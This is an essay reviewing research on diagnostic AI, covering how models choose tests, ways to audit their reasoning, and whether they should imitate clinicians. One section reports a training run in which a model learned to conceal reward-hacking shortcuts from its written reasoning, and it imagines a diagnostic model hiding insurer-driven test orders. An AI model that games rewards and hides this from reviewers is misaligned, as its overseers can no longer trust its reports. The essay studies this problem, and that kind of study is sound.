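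*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) presents a more optimistic view of written reasoning. Across 3,033 combinations of a case and a model, diagnosis and reasoning scores had a correlation of 0.85, which the paper interprets as ruling out superficial pattern-matching. But the reasoning was scored on how well it matched an expert panel's reasoning, and an argument constructed afterwards to support a correct diagnosis could also score well. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) therefore treats faithfulness as separate from correctness and completeness.

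Finding a model's reasoning sound in one case is also weak evidence that it will be sound in the next. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026) found that models reasoned inconsistently across clinically similar cases.

### Training explanations to look right

Developers could try to solve this by training models to give better reasons, but a small training run at Google suggests that such training can make explanations less informative. The run, which was separate from any production model, penalised shortcuts in the model's written reasoning, meaning ways to earn the training reward without doing the task properly. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures for this run from *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name.

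During the run, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The model took 11.2% of its shortcuts without mentioning them at the start and 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

The run did not involve medicine, but a diagnostic model could learn the same habit. Suppose a model orders some scans because a patient's insurer pays for them, and it mentions the insurer in its written reasoning. Clinicians grading the reasoning mark it down. Training can then raise the grade by changing which scans the model orders, or merely by removing the mention of the insurer. Reviewers who see only the reasoning can't tell which happened.

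### Tracing the probabilities in Decision2Care

Decision2Care does not write explanations, but Bao and colleagues built in a log of its decisions. For each decision, the log records the question (such as "Should this test be ordered now?"), the information available, the probability of every option and the rule that turned the probabilities into an action. A reviewer can see how the system ranked the options and can repeat the question with a finding removed.

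Repeating questions is practical because Decision2Care takes a median of 2.2 seconds per work-up, compared with more than 90 seconds for MIRA-v2, a related agent that runs on a language model. Over five runs on 546 emergency admissions covering 12 diseases, Decision2Care diagnosed 86.5% correctly. MIRA-v2 scored between 86.1% and 91.7%, depending on its language model. A hospital could therefore have the more detailed log if it accepted accuracy about five percentage points lower than that of the best MIRA-v2 version.

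Bao and colleagues used the log to find the results that mattered most. In 1,009 of the 2,730 runs, at least one action raised the probability of the correct disease by 0.20 or more. In 760 of these runs (75.3%), the largest rise followed a test named in the relevant guideline. An action picked at random from the same work-up would have been a guideline test about 30% of the time. The correct disease already led the differential on the history alone in 71.4% of all runs, which left less room for a large rise in many of the runs that didn't have one.

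This is good evidence that the system's probabilities respond to medically relevant results. It is weaker evidence about which strategy is better, because the guideline determined what counted as a success. The other 249 runs could contain both mistakes and useful discoveries. In 108 of them, the patient had cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), for which the researchers counted ultrasound, MRI and a nuclear scan as guideline tests, but not CT. If a CT report had revealed the inflammation, the run would still not have counted as a success.

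A trace can make a reasonable test look like a bad one, as with the unlucky D-dimer result. One patient with multiple sclerosis had a severe headache caused by meningitis. An MRI scan showed none of the typical signs, which lowered the system's probability of meningitis from 0.43 to 0.12. A spinal fluid test then raised it to 0.76. The MRI result was misleading here, but one patient's trace can't show how often the scan helps in similar patients.

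### Removing evidence

A trace shows how the probabilities changed, but a later result may have made an earlier one redundant. To find out what the final diagnosis depended on, Bao and colleagues deleted one source of evidence from the completed record and repeated the diagnosis. Removing CT reports lowered accuracy by 24.4 percentage points among the 303 patients who had them, and removing ultrasound reports lowered it by 16.4 points among 146 patients.

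Removing lipase and amylase caused a 9.9-point drop among all 152 patients who had these results, much less than the 54-point drop among those with pancreatitis. Removing the two together was sensible because either one might have been enough for the diagnosis, and removing them separately would then have made both look unimportant.

A removal test shows only how evidence affects the output that the researchers chose to measure. Removing routine blood tests, the physical examination or vital signs changed accuracy by no more than 1.3 points, but the system may still need the blood tests because they also guide treatment. When the researchers withheld electrolyte, kidney and glucose results, the system's average probability of ordering electrolyte replacement fell by 0.33 and that of glucose control by 0.23.

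The removals also helped explain the four cases in which the system was confident and wrong. All four involved the gallbladder, bile ducts or pancreas. In each, a single imaging report raised the system's confidence from between 0.23 and 0.47 to between 0.72 and 0.85. Without that report, the system reached the recorded diagnosis in three of the four cases.

The fourth was the pancreatitis patient mentioned earlier, whose ultrasound report misled the system. The system had never ordered pancreatic enzyme tests. Adding the lipase result from the hospital record did not correct the diagnosis, but it lowered the confidence to 0.62, below the threshold of 0.70, so the case would have gone to a clinician. The audit is useful because it identifies both the misleading report and a test that would have triggered a review. However, the researchers knew which diagnoses were wrong before they started.

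In one of the three corrections, the earlier case of bleeding after gallbladder surgery, the system became "correct" when the researchers deleted an accurate CT report. An improvement after a deletion therefore doesn't prove that the deleted evidence was wrong.

All of these removals tested diagnoses and treatments. To learn which findings led Decision2Care to order a particular test, a reviewer would have to delete a finding from the information available at that moment and run the model again to see which action it chooses. The log makes this possible.

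### Requested and recorded tests

Bao and colleagues also compared the system's requests with the hospital's records. On average, it requested 49.7% of the recorded blood tests, 65.9% of the imaging studies and 12.8% of the microbiology tests. These are the figures for the six most common diseases in the study:

| Disease | Patients | Recorded blood tests requested | Recorded imaging requested | Correct diagnoses |
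|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 148 | 16.6% | 89.1% | 99.9% |
| Cholecystitis | 129 | 69.8% | 76.2% | 77.7% |
| Bowel obstruction | 67 | 55.3% | 52.2% | 91.6% |
| Diverticulitis | 54 | 36.2% | 90.7% | 88.1% |
| Pancreatitis | 52 | 57.4% | 49.1% | 91.5% |
| Pneumonia | 21 | 79.7% | 68.8% | 45.7% |

The system was most accurate on appendicitis, where it requested only about one in six of the recorded blood tests, and least accurate on pneumonia, where it requested the largest share. Some diseases are harder to diagnose than others, so this pattern doesn't mean that matching the record lowers accuracy. The appendicitis result does show that the system could reach the recorded diagnosis without most of the blood tests that doctors ordered, some of which may have served other purposes.

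The system also requested tests that the hospital had not performed. The researchers combined extra and missed tests into one score, counting each extra test twice, so that a perfect match scores 0. Decision2Care averaged 0.71 on blood tests. A system that requested ten of 20 recorded tests plus seven or eight others would score about the same. MIRA-v2 matched the hospital's record more closely, scoring 0.58 to 0.64.

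Some of the extra requests were for imaging. The record contained a report for 72% of the CT scans that Decision2Care requested, 63% of the ultrasounds and 15% of the MRI scans. When there was no report, a reviewer can see how strongly the system preferred the scan, but not what the scan would have shown.

### Proving which findings are enough

Removal tests try only some of the possible changes to a record. A formal abductive explanation covers all of them, at least for a model simple enough to analyse. It is a minimal set of a patient's findings that guarantees the model's output, whatever the values of the other findings.

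Suppose a model diagnoses a heart attack if the patient has raised troponin (a sign of damage to the heart muscle) or is a man with chest pain. For a man with chest pain and raised troponin, the diagnosis has two abductive explanations, which are raised troponin alone and chest pain together with being male. Each is enough for the diagnosis and contains nothing unnecessary.

*Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning* (Sonna and Grastien, 2026) uses such explanations to compare a model with clinicians. It calls a finding, or a combination of findings, critical if clinicians would make the diagnosis from it alone. Under the paper's strict rule, a model is aligned with clinicians on a patient only if every explanation for its diagnosis contains the critical finding. If raised troponin is the critical finding, the example model fails, because it would also diagnose this man from his chest pain and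 sex alone. The model passes the paper's looser rule, which requires only that at least one explanation contain the critical finding.

An explanation can contain the critical finding even if the model doesn't treat that finding as sufficient for the diagnosis. Suppose another model diagnoses a heart attack only in men with raised troponin. For the man in the example, the model's only explanation contains raised troponin, so it passes even the strict rule. But the model would miss a heart attack in a woman with the same result. Sonna and Grastien's procedure first checks for missed diagnoses, but it would catch this error only if the data included such a woman. Software could check sufficiency directly by searching for any possible patient who has raised troponin but gets a negative diagnosis.

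Sonna and Grastien tested three simple models on two public datasets, one on heart disease and one on breast tumours. Every model gave a positive diagnosis in every critical case, so accuracy alone would not have distinguished them. Under the strict rule, however, a small neural network was misaligned in about 14% of the critical heart cases, and the best model in less than 6%. On the breast data, the best model was aligned in only about 14% of the critical cases.

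These percentages are weak evidence about agreement with real clinicians, because no clinician chose the critical findings. The method selected combinations of findings that never occurred in patients with a negative label, and the paper warns that experts need to validate such rules. The labels in the breast data may also be reversed, because the paper counts 357 tumours as cancers, which is the number of benign tumours in the standard version of the dataset. The proofs would be valid either way, because they describe how a model uses its inputs, not whether its labels are right.

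The method also needs a fixed list of findings. The heart models used 13 yes-or-no features, which allow 8,192 possible combinations. A language model that reads free text has no such list, so similar proofs would be far harder to get.

### Why knowing the reason is not enough

Suppose a reviewer establishes that an agent ordered a chest CT because the patient's sodium was slightly low. The agent may have found a useful sign that doctors overlooked, if, say, 6% of such patients have a pulmonary embolism compared with 2% of similar patients with normal sodium. Or the rate may be 2% in both groups, and the agent learned the pattern from a ward that happened to measure sodium early and scan many patients.

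The model could be the same in both situations, in which case its written reasoning, its probabilities, the effect of removing the sodium result and any formal explanation would also be the same. The situations differ in their patients, so inspecting the model cannot reveal the difference.

To find out, researchers would have to look for embolisms in patients with low and normal sodium, whether or not a clinician suspected one. They would need about 370 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between embolism rates of 6% and 2%. Existing scans could mislead them, because clinicians chose whom to scan. Even if the difference were real, someone would still have to decide whether a 6% risk justifies the radiation and cost of a scan.

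Inspection is more useful for ruling strategies out. If adding a remark about the weather to the record changes what the model orders, a reviewer can call that an error without following up any patients. Researchers can also use inspection to choose which patterns to study. But reviewers have only existing medical knowledge to judge by, and one who rejected every unfamiliar pattern would reject the useful sodium finding along with the spurious one.

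### Clinicians' own reasons

It may seem unfair to demand a complete explanation from software, since hospitals let doctors order tests even though doctors can't fully explain their judgements either. Sonna and Grastien describe clinical reasoning as a mix of intuitive pattern recognition and structured analysis, and a doctor may recognise a pattern without being able to list its parts.

Some clinicians already accept AI on similar terms. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Kuo, Freethy and colleagues, 2024) reviews 44 studies based on interviews and focus groups. In one study, 20 doctors and nurses at an American hospital that used AI to detect sepsis were generally willing to trust the system without fully understanding it. In another, whose participants mostly worked in genetics, trust depended on the AI's reliability, competence and "intentions". These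 interviews show what clinicians will accept, but not how accurately they can report their own reasons.

Researchers often accept clinicians' reasons without testing them. Bao and colleagues asked three intensive-care doctors to predict which of 72 patients would die, and to mark the records essential to their predictions. Decision2Care had read 92.8% of the available records that the doctors marked. But the researchers did not test whether the doctors' predictions would have changed without those records, although they did run a similar test on the system's diagnoses.

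That test is easier to run on a model than on a doctor, because a doctor can't forget a result and start again. Researchers could give different versions of a case to different doctors, but they would learn only about the group's average behaviour. The hint experiment would be easier to adapt for doctors, but Afolabi and colleagues ran it only on models, so we don't know whether doctors would acknowledge a misleading hint more often than Claude did.

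Other differences between doctors and the model also weaken the comparison. A colleague can ask a doctor about something that isn't in the record, such as how ill the patient looked, and the doctor can go back and check. Doctors also have different habits, so one may notice another's mistake, whereas a model has the same blind spots at every hospital that uses it.

The most important difference is that a hospital accepting a doctor's unexplained hunch can draw on years of results from doctors with similar training, although those results are incomplete for patients nobody tested. An AI that orders tests no doctor would order has no such history. Doctors' inability to explain themselves is a good argument against requiring a complete explanation from the AI, but it doesn't show whether those unusual tests help.

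## Arguments for and against matching clinicians

Hospitals have to decide how much freedom to give a diagnostic AI before anyone knows whether the unusual tests it orders help patients. Some arguments for making it work like a clinician are based on what clinicians know, and others on how hospitals and courts operate. The arguments against are based on errors in clinical practice and differences between people and software.

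### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Experienced clinicians notice signs they can't describe, and those signs affect which tests they order. One reason to train a model on clinicians' decisions is that it might acquire some of the knowledge behind those orders by copying them.

There is good evidence that clinicians have knowledge they can't easily explain. *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (2026) lists "clinical sense", an overall impression that experienced practitioners struggle to put into words, among the inputs to a medical decision. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) describes nurses in neonatal intensive care who correctly recognised babies developing life-threatening infections without seeing their blood results, but couldn't explain how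 they did it.

It is much less clear that copying orders transfers this knowledge. Suppose 100 babies have identical charts and 10 of them have an infection. A nurse thinks 10 babies look ill, has them tested, and finds 8 of the 10 infections. The records contain 100 identical charts, 10 of which led to a test, so a model trained on them gives testing a probability of 10%. It will find one infection on average if it tests one baby in ten at random, and none if it always takes the most probable action, which is not to test.

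Researchers recovered the nurses' knowledge another way, by studying individual incidents to find the cues the nurses had relied on. Some of these cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers confirmed the cues at other hospitals, then used them to create a training programme. If staff recorded such cues in the chart, even a model that doesn't imitate clinicians could use them.

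### Supervision and handover

A doctor who takes over a patient at the end of a colleague's shift must quickly understand what the colleague has ruled out and why. If doctors do this faster and catch more mistakes when a work-up follows a familiar pattern, an AI that follows that pattern will be safer to work with.

A better work-up doesn't help a patient if staff won't carry it out. Sengupta and Panda (2026), in *How Clinicians Think—and What AI Can Learn From It*, note that hospitals adopt simple rules partly because staff can easily teach, carry out, audit and defend them. Sokol and colleagues add that clinicians often ignore software that disrupts the way they work.

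Still, clinicians can handle some unfamiliarity. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), clinicians adjusted AI treatment plans that were more aggressive than their own. One clinician would have waited to see how a patient responded to fluids before adding a second drug to raise her blood pressure. Doctors also use MRI scanners without knowing the physics in depth. Sokol and colleagues note that they can do this because manufacturers, regulators and trained operators are responsible for making the machines reliable. No comparable system yet ensures that an AI's unusual choices of tests are reliable.

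Familiarity can also hide mistakes, since a supervisor is unlikely to question a needless scan that they would have ordered themselves. Researchers could test the argument by giving doctors half-finished work-ups, some conventional and some not, with errors planted in both. They could then measure how long the doctors took to understand each one and how many errors they found.

### The legal standard of care

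In malpractice cases, courts generally compare a doctor's conduct with accepted professional practice, known as the standard of care. A doctor who harmed a patient by following an AI's unusual plan could therefore be harder to defend than one who ordered the usual tests. This gives hospitals a reason to prefer an AI that orders the usual tests.

EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports that liability frameworks generally hold physicians responsible for exercising independent judgement when they use AI. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), the physician Robert Wachter recounts that Michelle Mello, a Stanford expert on health law, asked whether it is fair for a physician to face the lawsuit when an AI that was right the last 20 times goes wrong. Twenty correct answers in a row justify less trust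 than they may seem to, because a system that is wrong one time in ten still has a 12% chance of getting 20 in a row right.

But this argument is about liability for mistakes, not about which work-up is better for patients. Accepted practice includes tests ordered for fear of litigation, so an AI designed to be legally safe would keep ordering them. The standard can also change. Sokol and colleagues mention the view that overriding an AI that outperforms experts could itself be malpractice, although they doubt many of the claims that AI outperforms experts. According to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration has raised the possibility of assessing generative AI devices much as physicians are assessed. Liability for AI errors remains largely unsettled.

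A clinician can also remain accountable without the AI imitating clinicians. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises an article by two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, who argue that clinicians must answer for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes. They say clinicians should weigh the patient's circumstances, accept risk and take responsibility for the outcome. A clinician could do this while considering a test that only the AI had suggested.

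### Failures that nobody foresaw

Ordinary work-ups have a long track record, but the rarer harms of an unfamiliar one may appear only after a great many patients have had it. If 300 patients have a new kind of work-up without serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 1%. On this argument, a hospital should prefer the familiar strategy unless it has strong evidence for the new one.

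Long use doesn't guarantee that a practice is safe, though. Doctors give newborns antibiotics at the first suspicion of sepsis because delay can be fatal. Sokol and colleagues cite estimates that more than 98% of newborns treated this way receive the drugs unnecessarily or for too long, which has long-term dangers. A model trained to match clinicians can also fail in unfamiliar ways once its mistakes lead to situations outside its training data. Unusual work-ups lack a track record, but that is a better argument for introducing them gradually, with careful follow-up, than for never using them.

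### Copying mistakes and limiting the model to its teachers' level

The main argument against matching is that training on clinician labels rewards a model for reproducing clinicians' errors, biases and unnecessary tests. Sokol and colleagues cite misdiagnosis rates of up to 23% in fields that depend heavily on subjective judgement. Two common causes are sticking to a first impression and settling on a diagnosis before considering all the evidence, and experts seem more prone to both. Incentives also affect what clinicians order. Wachter (2026), in *Healthcare's Alignment Problem*, points out that patients, clinicians, hospitals and insurers often want different things, so an order may serve somebody other than the patient.

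Whether a model reproduces these errors depends on whether clinicians share them. Suppose there are two tests for a certain kind of patient, and one is better. If each clinician independently picks the better test 70% of the time, it will be the more common choice in the records. A model that always makes the more common choice will be right every time and outperform the clinicians it learned from. But if a shared habit leads 70% of clinicians to pick the worse test, the model will be wrong every time.

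A model trained by imitation can therefore outperform the clinicians it learns from by being more consistent, but it can't correct a mistake that most of them make or discover a useful test that none of them orders.

Supporters of giving AI more freedom often point to chess. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and by 2017 programs playing alone were better than the best teams of humans and programs. But a chess program can play millions of games against itself and learn who won each one, while a diagnostic AI has no equally accurate simulation of patients, and medical records lack the results of many alternative work-ups.

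### Different abilities

The best next step depends on the investigator's existing knowledge and on how much time and effort each step takes. A doctor at the bedside can press on a patient's abdomen in seconds, but software needs someone to do it. Software can process ten years of records in seconds and draw on information about more rare diseases than one doctor could remember. If these differences are large enough, the best work-up will be different for an AI than for a doctor.

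This argument is sound, but it doesn't show that the departures an AI actually makes are good ones. An AI that can't physically examine patients should presumably make full use of conversation. Physician judges approved 97% of the time of how Google's AMIE system drew out simulated patients' complaints, compared with 50% for physicians. Yet the agent in the Wharton simulation departed from human practice in the opposite direction, holding far fewer of the recommended conversations than medical students did.

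The AI's limitations also matter less when it works with staff who can examine the patient. A hospital would then want the best work-up the whole team can do, which might combine the AI's memory with a nurse's impression of how ill the patient looks.

### When a second opinion adds something

A second opinion is useful when it catches mistakes in the first. An AI trained to copy clinicians will tend to make the same mistakes they do, so an AI trained differently should be the better adviser, even if it is no more accurate.

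Suppose a clinician and an AI each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly in 10% of cases. In one scenario their errors are independent, and in the other the AI is also wrong in 80% of the cases the clinician gets wrong.

| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both are wrong | 1% | 8% |
| They disagree | 18% | 4% |
| Final error if a coin toss settles disagreements | 10% | 10% |
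| Final error if 80% of disagreements are settled correctly | 4.6% | 8.8% |

Independence helps a great deal if somebody can usually tell who is right, but it doesn't help if they can only guess. It also produces more than four times as many disagreements, and each takes time to settle.

A clinician and an AI can make the same errors even when they work separately. NEJM Clinician describes a case that an expert physician and an AI called Dr. CaBot assessed without seeing each other's reasoning. But CaBot had learned from the published case records of Massachusetts General Hospital, so it may miss the same things as the experts who discussed those cases.

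In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) tested how well radiologists use an AI's predictions. In the study, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 patients, with or without the predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI used only the X-ray and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the clinical history improved the radiologists' average performance, but seeing the AI's predictions did not.

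The radiologists weren't ignoring the AI, because their estimates moved towards its predictions. Diagnoses improved when the AI was confident and got worse when it was uncertain. To find out why, the researchers modelled how a radiologist combines the two opinions:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

An ideal reader gives full weight to their own reading (d = 1) and to whatever evidence the AI's prediction adds to it (b = 1). The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading (b was smaller than d). They also treated its prediction as independent of their own, although both came partly from the same image.

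Suppose a radiologist's reading puts the odds of pneumonia at 4 to 1, or 80%, and the AI's prediction taken alone would multiply the odds by four. If the two opinions rest on separate evidence, the combined odds are 16 to 1, or 94%. If both rest on the same shadow in the X-ray, the probability should stay close to 80%, because the AI has added almost no information. Agarwal and colleagues show that treating overlapping evidence as independent can make the AI's help harmful, while giving the AI too little weight does not do so by itself.

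This strengthens the case for a different kind of adviser. If doctors treat an AI's opinion as independent, they will make fewer mistakes when it is independent. But the experiment didn't compare more and less independent AIs, and it involved reading images rather than choosing tests. The researchers also defined the right answer as the average judgement of five chest specialists, so an AI that saw something all five had missed would have been marked wrong.

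The researchers calculated that, given the radiologists' mistakes in combining evidence, hospitals should leave most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would be worth giving to a radiologist with AI assistance.

### How clinicians steer the model

An AI can lose its independence after training by reading what a clinician thinks. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 versions of eight language models on 61 difficult published cases. Each model first worked alone, then received the case again with a clinician's diagnoses and suggested next steps. It was still instructed to do its own analysis.

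After seeing an expert's reasoning, the models had at least three next steps in common with the expert in 53.8% of runs, up from 20.3%. They also listed the correct diagnosis more often, by an average of 20 percentage points. Part of this improvement could come from the models repeating the expert's list, which contained the correct diagnosis.

The researchers then supplied reasoning from an imaginary inexperienced clinician, who had missed the diagnosis and proposed some harmful steps. On average, the models included the correct diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often than when they worked alone. The drop was almost 30 points for GPT-4o, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated, at least once, 78% of the suggestions that physicians had rated as potentially fatal. Gemini 3 Pro, at its high reasoning setting, repeated 11% of them.

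Models that resist bad advice may resist good advice too. GPT-4o always corrected a wrong diagnosis when a clinician argued for the right one, but it also gave up a correct diagnosis for a plausible wrong one 97% of the time. Versions of GPT-5 that reasoned before answering gave up a correct diagnosis 6–7% of the time, but accepted a valid correction only 26–28% of the time.

One easy fix, which Lopez and colleagues suggest, is to ask the most compliant models for their opinion before telling them the clinician's. Adding a statement that the clinician was unsure also largely restored the lost diagnoses in the three models they tested. Keeping only suggestions that a model made in more than half of its runs reduced the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%, but it also discarded about a fifth of the helpful suggestions. The clinicians' contributions were scripted and the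 cases unusually hard, so these rates may not apply to ordinary conversations or newer models. The results still show that an AI's agreement with a clinician is weak confirmation if the AI read the clinician's opinion first.

### The dispute over autonomous AI

An August 2026 article in the medical journal *JAMA* by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argued that AI working alone may soon provide better care than physicians, whether or not the physicians use AI. Emanuel is an oncologist and former White House health adviser. Both Khoslas have commercial interests in AI. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an AI company in which Vinod Khosla has invested, and Vinod Khosla also has investments in OpenAI.

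They argue that AI already does better than physicians at gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatments and managing some chronic diseases, and that once AI is consistently better than people at a task, adding a person makes the results worse. They conclude that autonomous AI will probably be ready for some medical work by 2030.

The article supports its claim about adding people with a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 in medicine. Combining people with AI improved results when people alone did better than the AI, and worsened them when the AI alone did better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone. The article attributes this to experts' distrust of algorithms and to the loss of skills that doctors stop practising. Rodman, who wants clinicians to remain accountable, has also noted that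 in multiple trials clinicians using AI did not outperform AI alone, according to the Massachusetts Medical Society's *Towards a Medical Superintelligence*.

These averages don't show that AI should handle every case. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, the AI beat most radiologists, but the best arrangement still left some patients to a radiologist. Most of the evidence that AI is better than physicians comes from simulations, as the *JAMA* article acknowledges. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) makes the same point and concludes that such studies do not establish safety or effectiveness in real care.

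The physician Sumant Ranji objects that doing well on measurable steps may not help patients. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, he cites a randomized trial in Kenyan clinics, where an AI support system improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. The trial tested AI as an aid to clinicians, so it is not direct evidence about AI working alone, but it shows why researchers should measure patients' health as well as the quality of the work-up.

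Wachter accepts that AI will often beat doctors when somebody has already assembled the relevant facts, but he thinks the article neglects what else physicians do for patients. He also cited an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed less accurately from laypeople's descriptions of a case than from a clinical summary. Emanuel and Baker-Butler object, in a reply included in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), that the laypeople were relaying somebody else's symptoms. They argue that a person with the worst headache of their life would not describe it as merely "bad".

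They prefer a study of 461 real online visits in which an AI questioned the patients directly. Its treatment recommendations were rated better than those of the physicians, who could see what the AI had recommended. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, commenting on what appears to be the same study, notes that it covered simple complaints, mainly respiratory and urinary. The AI was not confident enough to make a recommendation in 21% of cases, and the physicians who judged the recommendations were not blinded. The study is good evidence that AI can collect useful facts from patients with minor illnesses, but a clinic would still need somebody to treat the fifth of patients for whom the AI made no recommendation.

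Emanuel and Baker-Butler also stress the harm that physicians do. They cite 12 million wrong diagnoses a year, and studies in which 15–35% of older people living at home received drugs considered unsuitable for their age. To show that autonomous AI would be safer, they would need its error rate on the same patients. The figures are a more direct argument against training AI on clinicians' decisions, since a model trained on those prescriptions would learn to prescribe the same unsuitable drugs.

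Organised medicine has rejected the article's conclusion. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Axios that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine. In a survey reported by EMARKETER, 99% of physicians wanted the final say over AI-assisted recommendations. Physicians have a professional interest in that answer, and investors have a financial interest in the opposite one. But Prasad, a physician who describes the reaction from doctors as fierce, considers the article's central claim entirely possible.

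An AI that works without a physician could still work the way physicians do. Emanuel and Baker-Butler, for example, expect autonomous AI to prescribe treatments that follow guidelines. Removing the physician would weaken the argument that familiar work-ups are easier to supervise, but strengthen the argument about unforeseen failures, because nobody would be there to stop a bad plan.

### Clinicians' rules with better estimates

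Sengupta and Panda, two dermatologists in Kolkata, would let AI estimate what is wrong with the patient but would still choose an action using the kind of rule clinicians use. Clinicians often check a few facts in a fixed order and act on the first decisive one. For example, a danger sign such as sudden weakness on one side of the body leads to urgent action, however reassuring the other findings are. Such rules are ordinal, meaning they rank options without calculating how much better one is than another.

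They give two reasons for keeping such rules. Patients can often say that they fear a stroke more than daily medication, but not by how many units. And estimates of benefit are so noisy that calculating the best option can give unstable answers. If Δ is the true difference in benefit between two options and σ is the typical error in estimating it, then:

P(choosing the worse option) = Φ(−Δ/σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability of choosing the worse option is 16% when the difference equals the typical error, and 40% when the difference is a quarter of that error.

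Their procedure removes options in stages. It first excludes anything unsafe or unavailable, then excludes anything clearly worse than another option, and then treats options that differ negligibly as equal. Patient preferences and finer calculations are considered only after these stages. In their example, a patient with severe psoriasis, a history of alcoholism and a low income has five possible drugs. A system that added up scores might recommend an expensive biologic drug because its effectiveness outweighed its price, even though the patient couldn't afford it. The staged procedure removes that drug first, then methotrexate because it can damage the liver. The doctor and patient choose among the other three.

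The proposal handles absolute limits well, but the argument from instability is weaker than it looks. When two options are nearly equal, choosing the worse one does little harm on average. Fixed cut-offs can be unstable too, since a small error can push a patient across one. Somebody also has to set the cut-offs by weighing harms against costs, as in the dissection example, and ordinal rules are meant to avoid that kind of calculation.

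Sengupta and Panda acknowledge that badly chosen cut-offs could make a system too cautious. They haven't tested the proposal on patients, but they make predictions that others could check, including fewer low-value tests with no loss of safety. Their system wouldn't necessarily choose the same tests as clinicians, because it could learn to check facts in a better order and stop at better points.

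### Supporting reasoning instead of copying actions

Sokol and colleagues think developers train models to mimic clinicians' decisions largely because mimicry is easy to measure. They would rather have AI help doctors think, by filling gaps in doctors' knowledge, letting them compare the likely consequences of different choices, or helping them update their beliefs as results arrive. For a patient with chest pain, such a system might show how each possible test result would change the probability of dissection, and leave the choice of test to the doctor.

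This approach keeps responsibility with the doctor and doesn't require the AI to have a single best plan. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* found that clinicians used AI most thoughtfully when they already had several reasonable plans in mind. But clinicians can easily mistake information for a recommendation. One participant compared the predicted risk of death with and without diuretics, which remove excess fluid, and concluded that the AI was suggesting the drugs.

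Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists only probabilities and left the decision to them, and the radiologists' average performance didn't improve. Developers who offer this kind of support therefore need to show that it improves decisions, just as they would for a system that tells clinicians what to do.

### Fixed safety limits and a free choice of tests

A third approach is to let the AI choose its own tests within clinicians' safety limits. Sengupta and Panda's first stage works this way, ruling out any option that breaks a safety rule regardless of its expected benefit. A hospital might forbid contrast dye for patients dangerously allergic to it, require the AI to consider aortic dissection before it attributes severe chest pain to reflux, and send uncertain cases to a clinician.

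Such limits are easier to agree on than a complete work-up, and a supervisor can check that the AI follows them without understanding why it prefers one permitted test to another. They also leave room for the AI to notice what clinicians miss. But they cover only dangers somebody has thought of. A series of scans can be harmful even if each one is allowed, and an otherwise harmless blood test can be dangerous if waiting for the result delays surgery the patient needs. The limits would therefore have to cover total radiation, cost and delay as well as individual tests, so the AI could not be completely free to choose the order of tests.
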